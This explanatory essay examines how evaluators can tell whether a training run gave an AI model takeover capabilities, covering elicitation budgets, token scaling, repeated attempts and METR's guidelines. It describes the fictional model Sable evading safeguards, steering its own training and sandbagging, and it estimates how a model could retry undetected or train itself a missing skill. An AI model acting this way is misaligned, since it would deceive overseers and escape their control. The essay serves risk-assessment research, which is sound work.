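# Did a new training run give an AI model capabilities it could use to try to take over? How to tell, and why the answer depends on elicitation effort

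## What does it mean for a training run to give a model takeover capabilities?

With each round of training, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce a large AI model with somewhat different abilities from the last. Most of the new abilities are ones the company wanted. Some, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, could also be used to do great harm, and developers now test new models for these before release. One harm that concerns them is a takeover attempt, in which an AI system tries to gain lasting power that its developers and governments did not grant and could not take back. A model can gain the abilities for this without anyone intending it, because they are largely the same skills that make it a good programmer or research assistant. The purpose of a training run is therefore a poor guide to which abilities it added.

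A language model is made up of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it examples of good responses, and it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and the weights change to make high-scoring behavior more likely. All three stages use gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the result. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Asking what a run added means comparing a checkpoint from before the run with one from after it.

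A model's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. In testing AI models for extreme risks, this distinction goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). The paper proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how far a model could cause extreme harm (such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), and alignment evaluations, which test whether it has the propensity to do so. It also proposed a cautious rule for combining the two, under which a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend). Under this rule, a model's good behaviour so far doesn't lower the estimate of what it could do.

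An AI model would need more than one skill to take over. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, and five broad abilities matter most here. Cyber operations means finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks while evading detection. Long autonomous work means carrying a task through many dependent steps and adapting without human help when something goes wrong. AI research means building new AI systems or improving existing ones. Persuasion means changing what people believe and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Strategic planning means understanding several actors and their interests well enough to gain influence among them. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and they noted that people or other AI systems can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. So a training run that fixes a model's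 only serious weakness may matter more than a run that improves everything a little.

People who discuss a new model often conflate three questions: whether it can do more than the previous version, whether it can do more that is dangerous, and whether it could do so on its own behalf. A higher score in mathematics is evidence about the first question and perhaps neither of the others. If a model helps a skilled hacker work faster, the answer to the second is yes, but the hacker supplied the goal, the accounts, the money and the corrections. A model acting for itself would have only the access its developers had given it, plus whatever it could acquire, and it would have to act despite people whose job is to stop it.

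A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, breaks down the risk differently, into three factors. First, more capable models may be more likely to be misaligned without anyone noticing. Second, companies will use them more widely, with more access and less checking. Third, they would be better able to gain power if they tried. A capability test directly addresses only the third factor. The second means that danger can grow without any change to the weights, since a company can give an old checkpoint more access. The post also distinguishes between escaping a developer's control and taking over, which would require the system to out-compete humanity and would stay hard even if the company were reckless.

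Redwood Research has published guesses, which it calls very uncertain, about the risk from AI systems at different capability levels. Without measures aimed specifically at misalignment, systems that triple the pace of AI research would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure is about 5% for systems that speed up the research tenfold and 25% for systems just able to automate it completely. If these guesses are even roughly right, a developer who mistakes one level for the next would misjudge the risk by a factor of five to twenty.

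How capable a model is also depends on which conditions we mean. Suppose a woman learned French at school and gets a middling mark in an oral exam. Her elicited capability is the performance the examiner managed to bring out with the questions and time available. Her latent capability is the performance she would reach only after further training or other outside help, such as the fluency she would gain from three months in Lyon. Her operational capability is what she can do in a real attempt, when she is trying, with the means she has, for example when she has missed the last train in Marseille and badly wants to get home. She may do better then than in the exam, because the exam bored her or because she has a dictionary on her phone, or she may do worse if the examiner was generous with hints.

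A takeover attempt depends on a model's operational level of capability, but a test measures the elicited level. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. When a model fails a task, the evaluators may have elicited its capabilities poorly, and they have no principled way to tell whether anyone could have done better. This is tolerable in theory for misuse, provided that the evaluators are better than any would-be attacker at finding what the model can do. But a misaligned model pursuing its own goals might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

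I think that is right about failures and a little too simple about successes.

 

If evaluators give a model tools and hints it would lack in a real takeover attempt, its score can overstate what it could do alone. A training run can matter by creating a new ability or by making a latent one usable, and researchers disagree about which of these RL mostly does.

### The overnight run in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

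The best-known example of this question is fictional. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Barnett and Thiergart also worked) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle of the book is a story about a model named Sable and its maker, Galvanic. AI in Context's notes to a video retelling, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote the main passages. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic has it work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI.

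According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about an hour in, Sable's reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's safeguards no longer reliably detect dangerous thoughts. Sable then solves some of the problems in a way meant to make the next day's gradient descent reinforce certain thoughts in future copies. It could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

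Sable spends the sixteen hours thinking, not training. Galvanic has already finished the main training, and the weights change only the next morning. In the terms above, the story is about latent capability that becomes operational because Galvanic ran the model at a new scale. In AI in Context's video version, Sable instead reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and fine-tunes its own weights. The makers wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a takeover.

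Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a long argument about the run. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on alignment at OpenAI, finds the book too "binary". He argues that capabilities have grown continuously, that different skills pass the human level at different times, and that people who use AI become better at defence as the models improve. He concludes that developers should get more than one chance to learn from failure. In the comments he added that he did not expect an alignment technique to work one day and fail completely after a run like Sable's. A commenter replied that methods often look sound under light optimisation and break under heavier optimisation, so scale could well make things worse. Barak granted the point but held that developers would be able to observe the worsening.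 He also denied that the fictional run was a scale-up. He understood it as "one extra gradient step", which presumably used little compute compared with the training before it. He thought one step would not suddenly misalign a model unless it broke the model outright, which everyone would notice.

The remark about the gradient step only partly answers the story as written, because Galvanic's safeguards fail during the night's thinking, before anyone updates the weights. The remark also concerns propensity, and a small run might leave a model's aims unchanged while making it better able to act on them. For capability, Barak relied on the general trend in the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He read that length as roughly quadrupling every year, and inferred that appreciable time would pass between a model matching one top hacker, a top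 team and a leading state. This is a fair reason to expect gradual change, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair of checkpoints, because a trend across many models can be smooth even when single steps vary a good deal.

Others in the discussion doubted that developers would see trouble coming. One offered a toy model in which a system's estimate of its own chance of success rises by one percentage point a day, and the system acts only when the estimate reaches a threshold, such as 23%. Its capability grows smoothly, but its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. Barak answered that this assumes a single system that cares only about taking over. With many copies, and models from several companies, he thought some would probably get caught, and he cited a paper he co-wrote that had already reported some covert behaviour. Another co-author of that paper disagreed with him in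 the same thread, predicting that the rate of observed misbehaviour would fall to zero as models got better at recognising tests, and that this would look like progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill everyone or resist correction from the time after, when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that safety methods developed in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities. Barak accepts that AI systems could eventually cause a catastrophe if they all turned malicious, but if things go badly, he expects a series of growing failures that people failed to act on. Both positions therefore depend on what developers could measure along the way.

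### How large was the run?

A rough calculation, which is not in the book, puts the run in proportion. Suppose the GPUs are Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, and suppose that Galvanic gets 40% of that in practice. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, so:

200,000 × 57,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, has estimated that training Grok-3, a model xAI released in early 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sable's computation during the night comes to 1% of that. Other figures can be used to check this result. In the book, Sable produces over a trillion vectors during the night, and SuperSummary gives the size of its weight file as eight terabytes. At two bytes per weight, Sable has four trillion weights. At two operations per weight for each vector, producing the vectors takes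 about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2% of Grok-3's training compute. If Galvanic then trained on every one of those vectors, the training would take roughly three times as much compute as producing them, and the total would still be under 10% of Grok-3's.

So Barak was right that the run is small compared with the training of a large model, but we can infer very little from that about what capabilities it could add. Some training operations have much more effect than others. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant with a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that dangerous capabilities could arise with total compute held constant, through better algorithms or improvements made after training. They cite a case with no additional training, in which GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws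 to 71% when a different team built better tools around it.

Small improvements can also compound over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the task in about 5% of attempts. At 99%, it finishes in about 37%. A short test might barely detect that two-point improvement, but it makes success on the long task nearly eight times as likely. In real work, a model can usually fix some mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. Many small training runs also change nothing important, so a run's size alone doesn't show whether it mattered.

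Shevlane and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they considered which updates to a released model deserve a full new round of tests. They suggested judging the size of a change by either the additional training as a percentage of the original or the improvement on key benchmarks. A run like Sable's looks negligible by the first measure. The second is closer to what a developer needs to know, provided the evaluators worked as hard to bring out the old model's abilities as the new one's.

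## How much does measured capability depend on the effort spent eliciting it?

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators can write better prompts, give the model tools, let it work longer, let it try again or train it further. The elicitation budget is the data, computing power, output tokens and expert time they use to do this. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) For a model M and a budget e, let C(M, e) be the best score that anyone could get from M using at most e. The model's elicitation curve is the plot of C(M, e) against e.

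By definition, the curve never falls, because an evaluator with more resources can always leave some unused. A published score usually lies below the curve, because no team tries every method its resources allow. A graph of scores against tokens shows only part of the curve, for one set of tools and one level of expertise. All this assumes that the model tries to do well. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, raises different problems.

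With enough effort, elicitation turns into teaching. A candidate who does better in the French oral because the examiner allowed another ten minutes already knew the French, while one who does better after three months in Lyon has learned more of it. No sharp line separates elicitation from teaching, but evaluators can compare how much information they supplied with how much the task needs. An instruction to think step by step contains nothing about hacking, so a model that breaks into a server after reading it must already have known most of what it needed.

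### What an improvement is worth in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a hacking test, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted improvements into training compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a developer uses compute T to train a model, and a better prompting method raises its score on some test from 40% to 55%. If reaching 55% without the method would have taken training compute T′, the method's compute-equivalent gain is T′/T. A gain of 5 means that the method raised the score on this test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

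Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. So a run as small as Sable's could, on some tests, be equivalent to more than doubling the compute used in all earlier training. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
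|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5–50× |
| A request for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| An agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80× |
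| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on human examples, then RL on human preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | about 0.31% | 1× |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The last row shows how much a gain can depend on the choice of test. Multiplying the rows together would not give the combined effect of several methods. Eli and Joel, who tried to extend the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, judged the data too limited to forecast how such gains grow over time, and wanted experiments on how well the methods combine. Current models also have several of these methods already trained in, so although the 2023 figures indicate how large such effects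 can be, they don't indicate how much the same methods would add today.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Plain prompting takes the least effort of any form of elicitation, requiring little beyond an expert's time. It can reveal that a model failed only because it misunderstood what the evaluators wanted, but it can also give away the answer. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) distinguish general information from task-specific hints. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, evaluators can tell it, since the same text would help on every task. If it needs a hint that applies to only one task, the failure reflects a real weakness.

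Tools and scaffolds take more effort. A scaffold is a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and helps the model keep track of a long task. Building a good one takes engineering time, and running it uses more tokens. It can reveal abilities that a written exam would miss, such as debugging, because it lets the model see the errors its commands produce and respond to them. But engineers can build the hard part of a task into the scaffold, for example by adding a tool that finds the weakness in a network or a script that lays out the stages of an attack. The score then partly reflects the engineers' knowledge.

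In 2024, METR measured how much this kind of work had improved GPT-4's performance. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing broken servers, building simple websites, answering difficult science questions and resisting a program that tried to shut down the agent's process. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens. METR first tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The raw pre-trained model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training had added 26 percentage points, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

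METR then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool use and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and had a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily add much once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But a poor choice of scaffold can easily lower performance a good deal. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

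The study may have overestimated some gains and underestimated others. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so some of the 26 points might have been available without training. But METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, which did not offer RL, and it left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also didn't specifically test dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI had probably put less effort into, leaving more for an evaluator to find.

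### More output tokens

METR's agents stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens, but newer models often keep improving far beyond that. Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with the security company Irregular. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

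*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for seven benchmarks. It counts a curve as flat if, at the largest budget, the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Largest budget per attempt | Still rising at that budget? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's self-contained cyber tasks | 50 million tokens | Yes, for all ten models |
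| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | 100 million | Yes, for three of five |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 10 million | Yes, for all six |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 10 million | Generally for newer models, not for the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | For one of six, or two if told whether answers were right |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | Mixed, with very small gains |
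| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | No, flat for all six |

Most of the curves for cyber tasks had not flattened, so the scores are lower bounds even on what longer attempts in the same simple scaffold would achieve. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on an imitation corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two models had flat curves on this task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level, while a late checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. An earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

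More tokens don't help on every benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens, and nearly doubling that limit raised the score by 0.3 points. HealthBench scores barely changed after the first 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens are useful on tasks where a model can search, test its work and revise it, such as writing and running an exploit. They also warn that a flat curve may only mean that this particular way of using tokens has stopped helping.

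A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the fewest tokens that any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship was a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that most resemble a takeover attempt. AISI estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours long with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* noted in May. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for comparisons over time, because without it the newest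 models succeed too often for the method to produce an estimate.

Extra tokens don't change the weights or add knowledge from the evaluators, so any capability they reveal was the model's own. Telling the model whether its answer is right does add such knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the success rate by 25 points when the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and by 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain includes questions where the model submitted a correct answer and later abandoned it. For hacking, the feedback is often realistic because an intruder usually finds out whether a break-in has worked, but a model trying to win over an official may not find out for months whether it has succeeded.

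### Repeated attempts

Instead of letting one attempt run for longer, evaluators can let the model start again. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would see no successes 82% of the time, and might well report that the model can't do the task.

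In practice nobody knows p, and putting the measured success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed an estimator without that bias. The evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 200 attempts and k = 100, four successes give an estimate of 94%, three give 88% and two give 75%. Individual estimates vary widely, but their average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true value. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k. Attempts against a live network are often not independent, because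 one failed intrusion can change the conditions for the next.

An average over many tasks can also mislead. A benchmark score of 2% might mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each task, in which case 100 attempts at each task would raise the score to about 87%. Or the model might always solve two tasks in a hundred and never solve the rest, in which case the score would stay at 2%. Real benchmarks contain a mix of easy and hard tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the negative logarithm of the average success rate usually falls as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower than the exponential fall on a single task.

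The gains from repeated attempts can still be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an open model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. More attempts don't help when a model lacks the ability. One family of models with little training on code solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

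Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. For software, tests can do this automatically. On mathematics problems without such a check, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best, because neither method could pick out the additional correct answers. Newer models may also need fewer separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The ten shorter attempts usually did better, but on FrontierMath the three newest models did better with the single long attempt.

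In a takeover attempt, a model can realistically retry any part that it can carry out privately. It can test an exploit against its own copy of some software as often as its resources allow, and nobody learns of the failures. It can't retry as freely against a monitored live network or an engineer who reports suspicious messages. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection, and that detection ends everything. Even if the model can keep trying until it succeeds or is caught, its chance of success is only 2/(2 + 10), or 17%. If every failure is detected, the model gets only one attempt, so its chance is 2%.

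AISI noted in July 2026 that its simulated networks still had no active defenders and no penalty for a model that sets off an alarm. Another set of simulated networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), does include defences. In its tests, models could alter their malicious code to get past these defences, but they left warning signals behind, and results varied a great deal between runs. High variance helps an attacker who can retry undetected, but is a serious problem otherwise.

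### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the task

Further training is the most powerful form of elicitation, and the one most likely to teach the model new skills rather than reveal those it already has. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes little compute, but it needs examples of good performance, which can be expensive to collect for expert work. A few hundred examples may be enough to stop a model from refusing, giving up early or using its tools wrongly. If fixing those problems lets the model succeed at a task that the examples never explained, it already had the skill.

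OpenAI's early programming model, Codex, is an example of the other extreme. Chen and colleagues started with GPT-3 models, the largest of which solved none of their test problems on the first attempt. After they trained the models on 100 billion tokens, mostly of code, the largest solved 28.8%. Models that began this training with random weights learned more slowly but ended up just as good, so most of the skill must have come from the code. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Codex on correct examples of the kind of short function the test asked for, and its first-attempt score rose to 37.7%. There is a much stronger case that this second round of training revealed existing ability, because Codex could already solve 70.2% of the problems within 100 attempts before it.

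RL on the task needs no worked examples, but it needs a reliable way to grade attempts and enough computing power to generate many of them. It can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, 1,000 attempts will yield about 20 successes for training to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly produce none in 1,000. This suggests that a short run of RL mainly makes occasional successes reliable. During a long run of RL, each improvement can bring harder tasks within reach, so the model may learn to do things it had no realistic chance of doing at the start. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

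### METR's guidelines

Evaluators who keep adjusting prompts, tools and training until the score goes up may only be fitting their methods to the test. To prevent this, under METR's guidelines, evaluators divide the tasks into a development set, where they may try anything, and a test set, which they save for the final score. They begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold they have. Then they read the failures on the development set and sort them into three types.

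- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability, and a small fix works on nearly every task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or a model that hands in its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of what it learned earlier.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks.

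The evaluators work on all three until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the test set, where they still correct spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. They don't correct real failures, or tradeoffs that they already made a reasonable effort to fix on the development set. An outsider can check the procedure by reading the records of the failed attempts.

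A held-back test set shows whether an improvement carries over to new tasks, but not whether the model already had the skill, since fine-tuning on the development tasks may have taught it something general. METR's categories add a rough measure of how much help the model needed. If a small fix that works on almost all tasks turns failure into success, the ability was easy to elicit.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but acknowledged that evaluators might misclassify failures and so rate a model too high or too low. It called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR did not ask them to show that no such way exists, because another team might try 100 strategies and find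 one that brings large gains within a week.

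## What could a model do on its own behalf if it were trying?

When METR's evaluators say they know of no easy way to raise a model's score, they are describing what people can get the model to do. A takeover attempt would depend on the model's operational capability, because nobody would be improving its prompts and the people around it would be working against it.

A latent capability becomes operational only if the model is trying, can reach the skill without anyone else training it, and has the access and time to use it. "Trying" here means only that the model directs its abilities at a result and keeps going, and implies nothing about feelings. Suppose a model knows enough about software to find an undiscovered flaw in a company's payroll system. If it gives up after the first failed command, it isn't trying. If it could find the flaw only after practising on a thousand similar systems,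 it needs either a trainer or some way to arrange the practice itself. If its session ends after an hour, on a machine with no connection to the payroll system, it lacks the time and access to use the skill.

A training run that only made this model more persistent would teach it nothing about payroll software, but it might let the model use what it already knows. A developer can also supply a missing condition without training, by letting sessions run for a week or giving the model an account on the company network.

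The condition about outside training is the hardest to judge, because models have some ability to improve their own performance. Self-elicitation is a model bringing out its own latent capabilities. The methods range from writing a plan before starting work, to building a tool, to training a copy of itself on material it has collected. A model that needs a capability right away may have time to write a plan or look something up, but not to complete a long training run.

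### Whose effort should a test imitate?

Developers need to know what a model could do on its own behalf before it tries, so evaluators have to stand in for it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by Joshua Clymer, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a hostile person could do with the model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how dangerously the model itself might perform if something in real use "unlocks" behaviour it did not show in tests. Evaluators use much the same techniques for both. They replace the person or model they are worried about with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous, and measure what it achieves.

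Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test score is a lower bound on what anyone could ever get from the model. The score can still be an upper bound on what one particular party will get, if the evaluators got at least as much from the model as that party would.

Clymer thinks it is fairly simple to compare evaluators with a human attacker, because the comparison depends on labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more of both than a lone terrorist who might try to misuse a model, and they can read the same published research. A model acting on its own behalf can't be compared by headcount, so evaluators have to compare its elicitation resources with their own one by one. The evaluators have experts, training data and permission to change the weights. A deployed model normally has none of these, but it may have far more tokens. A thousand copies using 50 million tokens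 each would use 50 billion in total, which is 500 times the most that AISI allowed for any single attempt at its simulated network attack. If the copies can share what they learn, the evaluators need enough expertise to make up for searching much less.

### The argument that evaluators will get there first

In an online debate about such tests, one safety researcher argued that ordinary fine-tuning is enough. An expert in the dangerous subject and an expert in language models would write worked examples together, with tools and reasoning suited to the model, then train the model on them and give it many attempts at the task. The model could surprise them only if it found a better way to bring out the skill than they had, did so at the first real opportunity, and had hidden the skill while they used RL to look for it. The researcher thought this unlikely for models that had learned mostly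 by predicting text, and expected people to find dangerous capabilities by the usual methods long before models became that good at finding their own.

The evaluators have an advantage because they can measure, adjust and try again for weeks, whereas a model preparing a real attempt can practise only what it can do unobserved. But the premise about predicting text is out of date. Developers now follow pre-training with a great deal of RL on long tasks, which rewards a model for finding its own way to a result.

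A related argument concerns skills that a model has not yet shown. Early language models could reason step by step when asked. They learned to do it efficiently, working through tens of thousands of tokens, noticing dead ends and avoiding similar ones later, only after developers trained for it with RL. Researchers then found that about 1,000 worked examples could bring out this ability in an ordinary model. Ordinary models apparently needed little training to reason this way, but they had not started doing so by themselves. One participant in a forum discussion concluded that a skill that takes a thousand examples to bring out cannot affect a model's behaviour before that training. On this view, a model that needs fine-tuning before it can plan and carry out a takeover won't carry one out without it, however little fine-tuning it would take. A skill would appear unprompted only in models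 much larger than the ones from which a short fine-tuning run could extract it.

The argument is strong when a model cannot pursue goals at all, since it would never try to acquire any skill. It is weaker for specialised skills, because a model that plans and programs well could work out that it needs to get better at, say, exploiting one kind of software, just as someone who speaks no French can decide to take a course. The model would then need examples, access to its own weights, computing power and some competence at training models.

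A rough calculation suggests that the computing power for the training itself would often be the smallest obstacle. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each of the 1,000 examples is 10,000 tokens long, which makes 10 million tokens in all. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one pass over the examples takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier for Galvanic's GPUs, this would take about 42 GPU-hours. A model of this size needs dozens of GPUs just to fit in memory, and several times as many for ordinary training, but 200 GPUs would finish the pass in about a quarter of an hour.

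Producing the examples could take much more computation. If the model succeeds at the task in 2% of its attempts and can tell which ones worked, it needs about 50,000 attempts to collect 1,000 successes. At two operations per weight for each token, this takes roughly 700 GPU-hours. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, collecting 1,000 successes takes about 14 million GPU-hours. The model could shorten the process by practising on easier tasks first, or skip it by finding examples written by others. Self-training is therefore most plausible for skills that a model already shows occasionally, and evaluators who allow enough repeated attempts will probably have seen those skills.

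### How well can AI agents train other models?

Researchers have begun to directly measure how well AI agents can train models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pre-trained model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and ten hours. The agent received no starter code or training data. It could search the web and use any training method, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks covered mathematics, science, programming, the use of software functions, creative writing and health advice.

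In one of the runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a model with four billion weights better at writing short Python functions. It assembled about 200,000 training examples and began a training run that would have taken nearly 15 hours. When the training timed out, Claude cut the set to 20,000 examples, trained again and tracked down a missing configuration file. The trained model's score rose from zero to 37%, and using Claude cost less than $5.

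The table combines results from Rank and colleagues with later ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same benchmark.

| Who or what prepared the small models | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (pre-trained models as they are) | 7.5 |
| Nobody, but with a few solved examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
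| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer scaffold | 39.0 |
| The small models' own developers | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent that Rank and colleagues tested, closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66%. Part of this improvement is less impressive than it looks, because adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the score to 18.1 without any training. Much of what the agents taught the models may have been how to format an answer.

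The results also vary widely by subject. At calling software functions correctly, models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, against 85% for the developers' versions. On competition mathematics, they averaged 7.5%, against 29%. The developers used far more computing power, but they wanted models that were good at everything, which is harder than training for one benchmark. A model trying to gain only one missing skill would also have the easier task, though.

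None of these tests had an agent train a copy of itself, which would differ in at least two ways. First, the copy would be hundreds of times larger than the models in the benchmark, so it would need more than one GPU. Second, good training data is easy to find for small, weak models, and stronger models wrote some of it. A frontier model has no stronger model to learn from, so it would have to rely on its own successes, human experts' work or a reliable way to grade its attempts. It would also have to accept the risk that training might change the copy's aims.

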